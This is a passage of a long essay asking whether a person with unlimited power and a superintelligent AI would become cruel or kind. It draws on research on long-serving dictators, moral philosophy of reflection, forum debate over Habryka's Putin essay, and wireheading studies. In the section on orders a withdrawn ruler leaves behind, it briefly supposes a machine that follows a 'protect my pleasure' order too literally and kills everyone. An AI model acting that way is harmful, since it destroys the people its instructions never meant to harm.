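*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) found that economies grew more slowly the longer a leader had been in office, whereas we would probably expect the opposite if time made rulers better. In data from 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009, each additional year in office was associated with annual growth per person that was about 0.13 percentage points lower. After twenty years, annual growth would be 2.6 points lower, which is a lot for countries where it averaged under 1.6 per cent. Long-serving leaders also presided over higher inflation and less democratic institutions. The effect on growth was smaller when Latin America was included, and in that larger sample it appeared only in young states.

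Economic growth is a crude measure of how well a ruler treats people, and long reigns might differ from short ones for reasons other than their length. Papaioannou and van Zanden note that a failing economy makes a successful coup more likely, which would remove bad managers early and make long reigns look better than they should. But leaders who can survive a failing economy tend to be good at repression, which would make long reigns look worse. Other economists have found that growth in autocracies rises over roughly the first thirty years of a *regime*, which may have several leaders in that time.

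For an immortal ruler, the likely causes of the decline matter more than its size. One is that a dictator's time horizon shrinks. The economist Mancur Olson compared a settled dictator to a bandit who stays in one place and lets his victims prosper so that he can tax them again next year. As the dictator gets older, or expects to fall, he has less reason to wait and starts to plunder. Another likely cause is the dictator's dilemma, in which officials are afraid to report bad news, so the dictator bases decisions on false information. An immortal ruler with a machine that gave him accurate information would have neither problem.

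*The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), the later published version of the paper, attributes part of the decline to the "winner effect", a change in the dictator's own personality. This is the cause that would still apply to an immortal ruler. We can't tell from growth figures alone how much of the decline is due to personality, so we can't tell how much of it such a ruler would escape.

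The evidence from oil states is also hard to apply. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear sign that long tenure slowed growth there, perhaps because rulers with oil money don't need to take as much wealth from the rest of the economy. A ruler supplied by a machine would need other people's wealth even less. But growth in these countries follows the price of oil so closely that a good deal of misrule might not show up in it. The settled bandit treats people well only because he lives off their taxes, so a ruler who didn't need taxes would lose that reason for restraint.

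Most hereditary rulers were born into their position, so if power attracts cruel people, they should on the whole be less cruel than rulers who fought their way up. In a forum discussion that followed Habryka's essay, one commenter described looking at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure. By their account, about half seemed to have been pretty good, while the rest had fallen under the influence of the nobles around them and ignored the common people in favour of their friends. The commenter thought an unbiased AI adviser might free such rulers from this influence, at least some of the time.

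This was an impression rather than a count, and another participant questioned it. Stories often feature a good king deceived by bad advisers, and people have obvious reasons to blame the advisers whether or not the king is at fault. If the impression is roughly right, though, the usual failing of a comfortable king is favouritism, and one would expect the same of a ruler who spends centuries with a few chosen friends.

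Some systematic research has examined how hereditary rulers perform, though not how kind they are. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (2017), Besley and Reynal-Querol studied leaders between 1874 and 2004. They found faster economic growth under hereditary leaders, but only where other institutions did little to constrain those leaders. They suggest that the prospect of passing on power gives hereditary leaders a reason to govern well. A ruler who never died would have no heir to plan for, but would have to live with the long-term effects of their own decisions.

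In *History's Masters* (2020), Ottinger and Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Royals often married relatives, and the children of closely related parents tended to be less able. This let the researchers estimate the effect of a monarch's ability separately from the circumstances of the reign. Abler monarchs left their states stronger, but where parliaments limited royal power, the monarch's ability made no difference. Character may work the same way. If so, unlimited power would not make the average ruler good or bad, but it would make everyone else's fate depend much more on who happened to rule.

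### How far these cases are from unlimited power

None of these people had the security that the thought experiment gives the ruler. The students in the experiments had power over a few strangers for an hour or so, and only because the experimenter allowed it. They knew they would soon be ordinary students again, which may have restrained them. Dictators had power for decades, but they could lose it in an afternoon, often along with their lives. They also needed soldiers to obey orders and farmers to grow food.

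Fear probably made many of these rulers crueler, while their need for other people probably restrained them. Unlimited power would remove both, and no ruler on record has been free of both. A dictator with oil money needs taxpayers less, but he still has to worry about his generals. A king who inherits a quiet country may have little to fear from rivals, but he still needs other people to collect taxes and fight wars.

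The record is also much too short to show whether the effects described here, even if real, would fade after a century or grow for ten thousand years. Hussein of Jordan, one of the longest-serving rulers in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data, reigned for about 46 years, which is less than 0.005% of a million-year reign.

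## Whether a cruel person who reflected would stay cruel

Philosophers have mostly used imaginary villains to study what ideal reflection would do to a cruel person, because they wanted to know whether a wicked person must be making some mistake. If cruelty always rests on a mistake, a machine that acted on its owner's extrapolated volition would never produce a cruel world, whoever owned it. Otherwise, it matters how many people are cruel without being mistaken.

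### Hume's knave and Brandt's test

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but cheats when he can profit without doing society much damage. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer the knave would accept. He could say only that an honest person's heart rebels at the idea, that the knave gives up his peace of mind for trinkets, and that knaves tend to grow careless and get caught, which a ruler with unlimited power has no reason to worry about.

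Hume thought that people can use reason to work out what is true and how to get what they want, but not what to want in the first place. In his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning. If he was right, perfect information would only make a cruel person better at cruelty, unless another of their desires conflicted with it.

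Hume also thought that nearly everyone has such a desire. He was sure that a man out walking would not step on someone's gouty toes as readily as on the pavement. This kindness is weak, and a little self-interest often outweighs it, but a ruler who has everything loses almost nothing by avoiding hurting people. Hume did specify that the walker has no quarrel with the other person, though, so his example does not cover a ruler's enemies.

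Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed a more exact test in 1979. A person vividly and repeatedly pictures all the relevant facts when they bear on a desire, while nobody praises or scolds the person. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. A man who hoards money because his family once went hungry might feel less need to hoard after looking at his bank balance enough times.

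Brandt expected most people's benevolence to survive the test. He thought children learn to dislike other people's distress by associating it with their own, which involves no false belief that the facts could correct. But people who lack benevolence wouldn't gain it from the test. Brandt accepted that fully rational people could differ in how much they care about others, and he considered separately which moral rules selfish people and benevolent people would support.

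Whether a cruel desire would survive reflection depends on where it came from. A ruler who hates a people because he blames them for a famine should hate them less after picturing its real causes often enough. A ruler who simply enjoys other people's fear may have no false belief to correct. Picturing the facts vividly can also weaken good motives. Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, pointed out that an official might stay honest only because he doesn't dwell on what a bribe would buy. People also get used to things, so a compassionate ruler who pictured torture in detail every morning for a century might stop minding it, and his compassion would then have failed the test.

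### Caligula without mistakes

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith made a stronger claim in 1994. He thought that when we say there is a reason to do something, we mean that any fully rational person would want it done in those circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant facts, no false beliefs, and desires that fit together as well as the parts of a good theory. If such reasons exist, everyone who reflected properly would want the same things, and a person who still wanted to torture others must have reflected badly. Smith discussed a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people. He thought the criminal was arrogant to trust his own judgement over that of nearly everyone else who has thought about it.

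This explains what would have to be true for moral reasons to bind everyone, but it doesn't show that they do. Smith's evidence was that people have sometimes resolved deep moral disagreements, such as the one about slavery, by arguing. But those people had to live with one another, and slave-owners also lost wars, while a ruler with unlimited power would face neither pressure.

Gibbard's counterexample is the "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows every fact, makes no error of logic, and has no conflicting desires. When he learns how much his victims are suffering, he learns only that his plan is working. Sharon Street, an American philosopher, argued in 2009 that such a person is possible and has good reason to torture people, because what anyone has reason to do depends on the values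 they start with. Smith could reply that Caligula isn't fully rational, but he would have to identify Caligula's mistake without assuming that cruelty is one.

If Street is right, the mere possibility of one coherent Caligula refutes the claim that reflection *must* make everyone kind, but it doesn't show how common such people are. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. That man is coherent too, but we don't expect rulers to be like him. Gibbard's Caligula is also much simpler than any human being. The historical emperor is said to have doted on his horse and been devastated when his sister Drusilla died. On Street's view, he may have had good reason to give up cruelty if it stood in the way of things he cared about more.

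### Habryka's case for Putin

How common such people are is the subject of *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which Habryka published in April 2026. He imagines Putin secure in his position, able to make himself smarter and wiser, and able to learn any fact or get the result of any experiment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty, as nearly everyone does, and he would want those people and things to flourish.
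2. Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, and much of what dictators do is a means of keeping power.
3. A ruler who hates particular enemies can torment them using a tiny part of his resources. Only a very unusual person would create trillions of new victims.
4. Suffering is unlikely to arise on a large scale as a by-product of other aims.
5. So the future he chose would probably contain far more good than bad.
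6. An empty future contains nothing good, and a future that followed the values of an animal or a machine would probably contain very little.
7. It would therefore be better for Putin's extrapolated volition to shape the future than for nobody's to.

The conclusion only compares possible futures, and one could come out ahead without being kind. Habryka doesn't think that all minds improve as they grow wiser. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very distant from ours, and allows that humans might also diverge radically from one another. He would prefer his own values to Putin's. But he worries that people who are terrified of a foreign leader getting superintelligent AI will race to build it first, and in their haste leave no human in control of it.

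The premise about friends is surely true, but it leaves out everyone who isn't a friend. One commenter was more afraid of a ruler who didn't care about some group of outsiders, or about animals, than of a sadist. A ruler who loved wild landscapes and didn't mind what happened to the creatures in them might cover planets with forests in which most young animals starve. Habryka answered that if a ruler were completely indifferent to a kind of person, probably none of that kind would exist, since nobody would bother to make copies of something they don't care about. This reply is reasonable for beings who don't exist yet, but rather frightening for people who are already alive, since they would have to disappear for it to come true.

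Habryka's premise about by-products relies on an example from farming. Someone who wanted only meat and had perfect technology would grow fat and muscle cells, which can't suffer, instead of keeping cows. Similarly, he thinks a ruler who wanted only admiration would get beings so specialised in admiring that little of the machinery for suffering would remain.

Another commenter noticed that if a ruler would have to care about the full depth of other people's pain before creating anyone who really suffered, he would also have to care about the full depth of their happiness before creating anyone who was really happy. The perfect admirers might feel nothing at all, which would leave an empty world. So Habryka needs a reason to think that people care more about whether others' happiness is real than about whether their pain is. Friendship may provide one, since most people want their friends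 to like them and not just act as if they did, though a bully may also want the victim's fear to be real.

### A ruler who hates Bob

The strongest objection Habryka had heard was that some rulers would torture their enemies forever. He asks readers to imagine a ruler who hates a man called Bob. The ruler could torment Bob on Earth, along with thousands of other enemies, and still have the rest of the universe to fill with better things. To make the future bad overall, he would have to keep creating victims, and Habryka thinks few people would see any point in torturing a trillion copies of Bob.

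One commenter thought this made hatred sound much too calm. In their view, the mere thought of Bob infuriates someone with an obsessive hatred of him, however much Bob is already suffering. Once Bob's pain has reached its maximum, only making another Bob still feels like hurting him more. That gives the ruler a moment's relief, and then the ruler needs another Bob. Habryka replied that this looked like a dysfunctional loop that few people would want to keep after thinking about it.

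The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to be rid of their hatred. But a different person would see that giving it up would mean less pain for Bob, and would therefore reflect in a way that kept it. The outcome seems to depend on whether the ruler suffers from his hatred or is proud of it. The definition of extrapolated volition doesn't help here, because the proud ruler wishes to be someone who never forgives Bob.

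The argument about scale also fails for a person who likes cruelty itself and has no particular enemy. Another commenter said that such a person might find as much depth and variety in torture as other people find in art, and would want more of it, in new forms, wherever there was room. Habryka accepted that this case is harder, but replied that it is extremely rare. He put the chance that Putin has this trait at about 3 per cent. He gave no data for the figure, but said he had almost always traced reports of such cruelty in powerful people back to propaganda.

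One reason to think he may be right is that many pleasures are conditional. People stop watching a film when it bores them, but parents keep looking after a baby through months of misery. A commenter who drew this distinction guessed that dominating others is more like watching films. If so, a ruler could lose interest in it without being argued out of it, though the commenter said he would not bet the world on this.

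### Ruthenis's reply

Ruthenis, one of Habryka's critics, argued that cruelty is a normal part of what people value and that many might endorse it even after reflection. He said that plenty of people seem to enjoy having a group that everyone is allowed to mistreat, and that a world that suited them might include such a group on purpose. Another participant objected that a trait could be part of ordinary human nature and people might still reliably discard it on reflection. Ruthenis agreed this was possible and said he might be too cynical.

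Ruthenis's other argument is about how much good the ruler would bother to create, and it applies even if the ruler isn't cruel. Habryka pictures a few victims in one corner of a universe full of flourishing people. Ruthenis pictures a selfish ruler who stores most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keeps only a small circle of people around him, who live and die at his whim. If 10,000 people in this circle are terrified and 10,000 are happy, the victims are half of everybody, whereas in Habryka's universe the same 10,000 would be a tiny minority among trillions.

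This is a good objection because the argument about Bob works only if the ruler's good wishes grow with his resources while his hatreds don't. Habryka replied that nearly everyone wants children and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. That seems right about people in general but is less clear about a ruler, whose descendants can spread through the galaxy only if he lets them leave. A ruler who wanted a family mainly for loving company might be satisfied with twelve relatives.

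Ruthenis thought giving Putin such power would, on balance, be worse than extinction. Habryka said he was more than 90 per cent confident that Putin's taste for frightening people, if he has one, would not ruin the future. Both judgments are guesses, and neither man claimed otherwise.

### How much a victim counts

People who agreed on a 90 per cent chance of a good future and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one could still disagree about whether the gamble was worth taking. If an empty future has a value of 0, the gamble beats it only if the terrible future is less than 9 times as bad as the good one is good. With a 99 per cent chance of the good future, the limit rises to 99 times. Someone who thinks a universe of torture is a thousand times as bad as a universe of joy is good should refuse both gambles.

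Some who answered Habryka give suffering even more weight than this. One would rather have no future than a new paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physics allows. On this view, Bob's suffering alone makes the future worse than none, even if the ruler leaves the rest of the universe alone. The same commenter was less sure about a paradise offered to people already alive, because they have their own goals and might reasonably choose to take the risk.

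Habryka thinks this gives suffering far too much weight. He asks whether you would accept a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture once every 10,000 years. That is roughly the same proportion as one permanent victim for every 3 trillion happy people, and most people would probably accept. His critic answered that a tenth of a second of torture may be a different kind of experience from years of it, since much of what makes torture terrible is dread, exhaustion and the knowledge that it will go on. The critic also objected that accepting pain in return for your own happiness is different from making Bob accept it in return for someone else's.

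Psychology can't settle this disagreement, because two people could agree exactly about what Putin would do and still disagree about whether an empty universe would be better.

### Fanatics

Habryka agrees that some people would ruin the future, but thinks most of them would have to be fanatics, and that fanatics are too mentally damaged to win and keep powerful jobs. This offers some protection if the ruler has to compete for power, but none if power comes by inheritance or luck, or if the fanaticism develops once the ruler no longer needs a clear head.

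Ruthenis gave the example of a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. Ruthenis suspected that this wish would survive the discovery that there is no God to require it, because by then it might have become part of the zealot's picture of a just world. Another commenter doubted that the zealot would need to give up his belief, since with unlimited power he would be more or less a god and could stage the miracles his faith describes. If he had always believed that God is content for people to go to hell, then being content with it himself as God would not contradict his belief.

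The participants also disagreed about how many fanatics there are. One commenter cited work that counted hundreds of millions of people worldwide as ideological fanatics, including 200 to 250 million Christians. The work described the typical fanatic as someone who has no moral doubt, defends a doctrine at all costs and can't be reformed, but it counted anyone who supported violence for a cause. Habryka objected that supporting violence is very different from fitting that description, and thought the numbers were at least a thousand times too high for people who do fit it. A defender of the work conceded that 200 million was too many but guessed that perhaps a quarter of them, about 50 million people, would fit.

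Habryka's main evidence was that most people caught up in a violent movement turn out to be fairly normal once the movement collapses and those around them start to disagree. This supports his view about extrapolated volition, since it suggests that their beliefs depended on the agreement of people around them and that they would drop those beliefs if fully informed. But it also suggests that a fanatical ruler might stay fanatical in practice, since nobody could make the movement around such a ruler collapse.

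### When the order of learning decides the result

A forum writer who answered Habryka in May 2026 questioned whether a person has just one extrapolated volition. In the writer's example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind, and his final values depend on which he gains first. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that the Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, is embarrassed, and gives up his antisemitism. If the self-control comes first, he realises that his values might drift and make him more like the people he hates, so he fixes his hatred in place before he can learn anything that would weaken it.

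A person who reasons badly can misread even perfect information, for example by noticing only what confirms an existing belief, so putting knowledge first may not be as safe as it seems. Improving the reasoning first would help, but that already alters the person's mind, and somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement.

A critic replied that the Hitler who protects his hatred from the facts hasn't extrapolated his volition, because he has avoided finding out what he would want if he knew them. A woman who wants to go to a Chinese restaurant stops wanting to go when she hears that it is closed. Nobody worries that her values have drifted, because she wanted a meal and the restaurant can't provide one. If Hitler hated the Jews because of what he thought they had done, learning the truth should change his mind in the same way.

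As a point about definitions, this seems right. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal also allowed for a person's wishes to develop in different ways, and it uses the word "spread" for how far the results differ. If half of Hitler's possible paths led to hatred and half away from it, his extrapolated volition would be widely spread on that question. This leaves open what the machine should do when it has only one person to consult and that person's paths lead to different results. The definition also doesn't protect anyone from a real ruler who gets the self-control first and uses it.

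The May writer had a better example of path dependence, one in which nobody refuses to learn. Most people dislike beer when they first taste it, but many come to enjoy it if they persist. Someone who persisted and someone who stopped after one glass could both know everything about beer and be content to stay as they are. If kindness and cruelty are partly acquired tastes, a ruler might have two reflectively stable end points, and early experience might decide which one he reaches. Hitler could give up every false belief about the Jews and still enjoy feeling superior to other people.

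The critic doubted that many tastes depend as little on factual beliefs as this one. To feel superior, a person has to believe he is superior, and the evidence may not support that belief. The critic also described taking prescribed opioids, thinking about them constantly for a month, and gradually coming to see them as not worth wanting. The critic didn't even enjoy the next dose. This is one person's experience, and opioids have plainly affected many people differently.

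The comparison with beer also leaves it unclear what full information means. A ruler who has never cared about anyone doesn't know what it is like to love a friend, and he may be able to learn this only by becoming someone who does. He would then judge life with and without friendship by a friend's values. If the machine merely describes friendship to him, he may be unmoved. So his extrapolated volition could depend on whether the machine lets him try kindness or only tells him about it, and the definition doesn't make clear which is correct.

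Several people in these discussions gave numerical estimates of how common bad end points are. None of them had measured anything, and they were answering different enough questions that their estimates don't always conflict.

| Who guessed | What the guess is about | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Putin's taste for frightening people would not ruin the future | over 90% |
| Habryka | Putin values torture for its own sake | about 3% |
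| The May 2026 writer | People who would still value others' suffering when all-powerful and safe | 5% to 50% |
| A commenter on that post | People with more sadism than empathy when nothing threatens them | about 1% |
| The same commenter | The chance that someone who gained unlimited power would be such a person | about 10% |
| Another commenter | People who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection | under 5% |

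The May writer's range may be so high partly because it doesn't separate people who would punish a few enemies from those who would fill a universe with victims. The commenter in the last row made this distinction and thought even 5 per cent was a lot for the second group. The rise from 1 to 10 per cent reflects a belief that cruel people are more likely to seek power and get it.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same view of the good. If there are moral truths, people might discover them and not care. If there are none, people's conclusions would depend on the values they started with and how they reflected. They see more hope in bargaining. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and someone who wants untouched wilderness can divide the galaxies between them, and each gets most of what they want without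 changing their mind. But bargaining requires several people with power, so a lone ruler would have nobody to bargain with, and nobody else could insist on values the ruler lacks.

### Whether the ruler would reflect at all

Some of Habryka's critics worried less about what Putin would conclude than that he might never think about it. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler might ignore a machine that told him something strange, contradicted his convictions, or told him he had been a bad man. One commenter expected narcissists to find reflection painful and seek ever more extravagant admiration instead, while believing they were growing wiser.

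Habryka found this hard to imagine in Putin, who is competent and understands the value of intelligence and information. Putin would have centuries to improve himself, as slowly as he liked, and would be unlikely to want to become less intelligent. Habryka thought a person would have to work to stay the same for thousands of years.

That is a good argument that the ruler would become cleverer and better informed, but as another commenter pointed out, it doesn't follow that he would reconsider what he wants. A chess player can study openings for fifty years without asking whether chess is worth playing. Similarly, a ruler might ask the machine thousands of questions about how to extend his life and never ask whether the people in his prisons deserve to be there. Many intelligent people have little interest in this sort of question, and Putin may not be unusual in that.

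Facts he learned for other purposes could still change him. He might read the prison files while looking for something else and find that half the inmates were innocent. That would give him a reason to free them if he had locked them up because he thought they were guilty, but not if he had done it because he liked having prisoners.

Habryka said he was defending only the case in which Putin has a well-aligned AI and reflects with its help. He expects most ways someone like Putin could gain total power to turn out much more stupidly than that. An obedient AI might offer to work out what its owner would want on reflection, but the owner would have to accept the offer and then let the AI act on an answer he might hate.

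## The ruler who withdraws into pleasure

A ruler who never reflects on his values may still be changed by what he happens to see and hear, unless he shuts the world out. In an example from the critic who saw kindness as a small target, Genghis Khan orders an AI to make everyone else suffer forever, and then shuts the world out by wireheading himself, deliberately or by mistake.

Wireheading, named after electrodes, means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in the brain instead of through its normal causes. Ordinary pleasure usually depends on events outside the head, and it fades, so a hungry man enjoys his first plate of dumplings more than his fourth. Drugs produce pleasure more directly, but the brain adapts to them. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of the practice, each dose does less than the one before, and afterwards the user feels the opposite of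 what they took the drug for, so a calming drug leaves them anxious. The essay claims that electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres avoid both problems. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) suggests that people may look down on drug pleasure only because drugs tend to make the rest of life worse. A ruler whose machine did all the work would avoid one of those harms, losing a job.

In the extreme form of wireheading that the example assumes, the ruler feels wonderful and nothing else happens to him. A ruler who spends centuries in a simulation, by contrast, still does things, encounters surprises and may get bored. If his companions there have minds of their own, he could even learn to get on with them, though his subjects outside would gain nothing until he came out.

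### Why more time would not help

The optimist measured time by lived experience rather than calendar years, and a wireheaded ruler has almost no lived experience. He talks to nobody and learns nothing about anyone. He also never feels the boredom that the optimist expected would push a tyrant toward better company. After 900,000 years he is no kinder than on the day he withdrew, and the machine is still carrying out his orders.

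The most likely exception the optimist could think of was someone too deluded and violent ever to grow. But Genghis doesn't need to be deluded. He gives the orders while his mind is working normally, and loses the capacity to grow afterwards.

The argument from time fails for any ruler who withdraws into pleasure for good. But the optimist asked for a reason to think many rulers would withdraw, and this point doesn't provide one.

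### The orders left behind

A ruler's withdrawal into pleasure hurts nobody by itself. If Genghis had wireheaded himself before giving any orders, many people would have been better off. What happens to everyone else depends on what the machine does in the ruler's absence.

| Last order before withdrawing | World left behind |
|---|---|
| Keep everyone in misery | Cruel |
| Keep the peace and don't bother me | Indifferent |
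| Help people with whatever they want, as long as they don't hurt each other | Fairly kind |
| Use everything you can to protect my pleasure | Possibly empty |
| Make everyone feel as I do | Blissful, but perhaps against people's wishes |
| None | People manage without the ruler |

Nearly every ruler who withdrew on purpose would have a reason to leave some version of the fourth order, since he would want his pleasure to last without interference. A machine that followed this order too literally might treat people as a threat or as raw material and kill everyone, even though the ruler wished them no harm.

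Good orders can also go bad when nobody revises them. A ruler who loved his people might order the machine to give every family a farm, and never learn that their great-grandchildren hated farming.

A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, the May 2026 reply to Habryka, imagined something like the fifth order. The commenter thought many religious people would cope badly with proof that their religion was false, and might wirehead everyone to deal with their disappointment. This was only a guess, and most people who lose their faith today seem to carry on with their lives.

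### Rats and patients who stimulated themselves

The main evidence that wireheading might be hard to resist comes from animals. In experiments published in 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University passed small currents through electrodes in rats' brains. According to *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of the period, a rat would go back to the place where it had been stimulated, as if looking for more. When they gave rats a lever that switched on the current, some pressed it hundreds of times an hour.

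*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to their feet to reach a lever that delivers this kind of stimulation. With unlimited access, they may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. The paper also recounts an unpublished story about macaques at an air-force base. One monkey gripped its switch so tightly that the experimenter couldn't pull it away, and a mechanic solved the problem with a motor made for retracting an aeroplane's landing gear.

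A ruler has far more options than a rat in a bare box, so the human cases might be a better guide. But there are very few of them, and they are troubling.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* discusses an experiment his group published in 1963. The researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain, labelled each one "rewarding" or "aversive", and gave him a lever and a button to operate them. While he used the controls, they kept changing which electrodes he was activating and how strong the current was. The paper treats this as a clear case of mind control. In 1972 Heath reported using stimulation to try to change a young gay man's sexual orientation. The man pressed his button more than a thousand times in one session, and protested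 when the researchers disconnected him.

It is doubtful that patients like these could freely refuse, and no ethics committee would now approve a repeat. The results were also inconsistent. Heath had reported immediate relief from chronic pain when he stimulated the septal area, the region Olds and Milner had used. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* recounts that a later researcher, Gol, controlled pain this way in only one of six patients. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* adds that another researcher, Schvarcz, gave partial relief to 12 of 19 patients, and that stronger currents brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Others reported flushing and nausea.

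In 1986 the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the most alarming case, a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. To treat it, her doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back.

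She was one patient, and she was in pain to begin with. *Wireheading Done Right* claims that people feel compelled to stimulate themselves when they are suffering, but can leave the button alone when they already feel good. If so, a healthy, comfortable ruler would be at less risk than she was, though hardly anyone has tested the claim on healthy people.

### Wanting without liking

Her behaviour doesn't look much like bliss, perhaps because the urge to get something can be separate from the pleasure it gives. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call these "wanting" and "liking". *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that researchers judge liking in rats from their recognisable facial reactions to sugar, and wanting from how hard they will work for a reward. Interfering with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, doesn't change these facial reactions, and boosting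 it isn't enough to give people pleasure. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Robinson's conclusion that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need it.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge suggests that this may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures. It also means that the lever experiments measure wanting, so a rat that presses until it collapses may not be enjoying itself. Berridge and a colleague, Morten Kringelbach, raised the same doubt about Heath's 1972 patient. Heath described the patient as overwhelmed by euphoria, but the published reports never quote him saying it felt good.

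Whether a withdrawn ruler is in ecstasy or merely can't stop makes no difference to his subjects, but it does affect how he might end up that way. The lever experiments don't show how much pleasure the stimulation brings, so they are poor evidence that rulers would choose wireheading for the pleasure. They are better evidence that a ruler could end up wireheading by accident, since someone who would never have chosen it could still develop a compulsion. He might try a new kind of stimulation for one afternoon and be unable to stop.

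A commenter on the May reply thought such blunders were unlikely with a superintelligence available, because anyone would at least ask its opinion before permanently changing themselves. That seems right when the ruler knows the change is permanent, but it is less reassuring about an afternoon's experiment or a gradual change. *Wireheading Done Right* points out that people on methamphetamine often repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours, because the drug makes them keener on whatever they are doing. A ruler who used something milder to brighten dull meetings might not see any single increase in the dose as a decision to withdraw.

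### Whether people would choose a pleasant illusion

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would choose to withdraw into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He thought that people would refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

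Most people say they would refuse to connect to the experience machine, at least when the choice is presented as Nozick presented it. In a 2014 survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, only 16 per cent said they would connect. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven got 29 per cent in a similar survey in 2018.

Refusals could also come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students that they had been living in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to stay or go back to reality. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and others that they were rich artists living in Monaco.

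Weijers tried to remove the bias another way, by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his time in a machine and half in reality, and now had to choose between them. Hindriks and Douven asked respondents about their own lives but offered the pleasant experiences in a pill instead of a tank.

| Survey | Choice | Chose the artificial experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine | 16% |
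| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, really a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, really a prisoner | 87% |
| Weijers | What is best for the stranger | 55% |

De Brigard's students split almost evenly between staying in the machine and leaving it when they knew nothing about their real lives. If they had cared only about keeping the life they knew, nearly all would have stayed, and if they had cared only about reality, nearly all would have left. So status quo bias probably explains a good part of the refusals, but not all of them. It is hard to be more exact because different groups answered different questions, and some of the groups were small. The pill results suggest that part of the resistance is to tanks and electrodes. Hindriks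 and Douven also offered a pill that improved how well people functioned in real life, and 89 per cent accepted it.

The surveys probably overstate how many people would choose wireheading, because Nozick's machine offers what seems to be a full life, with friends and achievements, while wireheading offers only the feeling. A ruler would also have an even better real life to give up than the rich artist. But some people refuse because they worry that the machine might break down or that their families need them, and a ruler with a reliable superintelligence could set both worries aside. A ruler would also have to keep refusing for a million years, while survey respondents only have to refuse once.

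Nozick let his users out every two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next experiences. A wireheaded ruler who took ten-hour breaks on this schedule would get about 570 years of ordinary life in a million years, which might be enough for the optimist's argument to apply again. But if Genghis needed 200 years of ordinary life to tire of cruelty, as the optimist supposed he might, his subjects would have to wait about 350,000 years. With ten-minute breaks, he would get less than ten years of ordinary life in a million years.

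### Whether a sadist needs victims

A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* suggested that artificial pleasure might spare a cruel ruler's victims. The commenter argued that sadists really want the feeling that power over others brings, so they would no longer need victims if they could have that feeling, or a stronger one, without hurting anybody. As evidence, the commenter said that a sadist who began to feel awful every time they hurt someone would probably stop.

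Habryka replied that this reasoning leads to wireheading, and that he would be surprised if most people chose it. He thought that not every preference can really be redescribed as a wish for the enjoyment of satisfying it, though doing so is tempting. He pointed to the story in *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) about a robot that always does whatever will get it the most stamps. Some philosophers in the story decide that the robot must really be trying to raise a counter in its memory, because it knows about its stamps only through that counter. The narrator shows them that they are wrong by offering the robot either one stamp or ten extra points on the counter. The robot takes the stamp, and it does so again when the narrator offers to set the counter to its maximum instead. It uses what is in its head to predict what will happen outside, but it pursues stamps in the outside world. Soares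 thinks that people can care about the outside world too, as a mother does when she jumps in front of a car to save her child.

The story shows that a mind *can* want things beyond its own feelings, but not that sadists do. The test of the sadist who feels awful doesn't settle the matter either, because a man who got a migraine every time he visited his brother might stop visiting but still care how his brother is doing.

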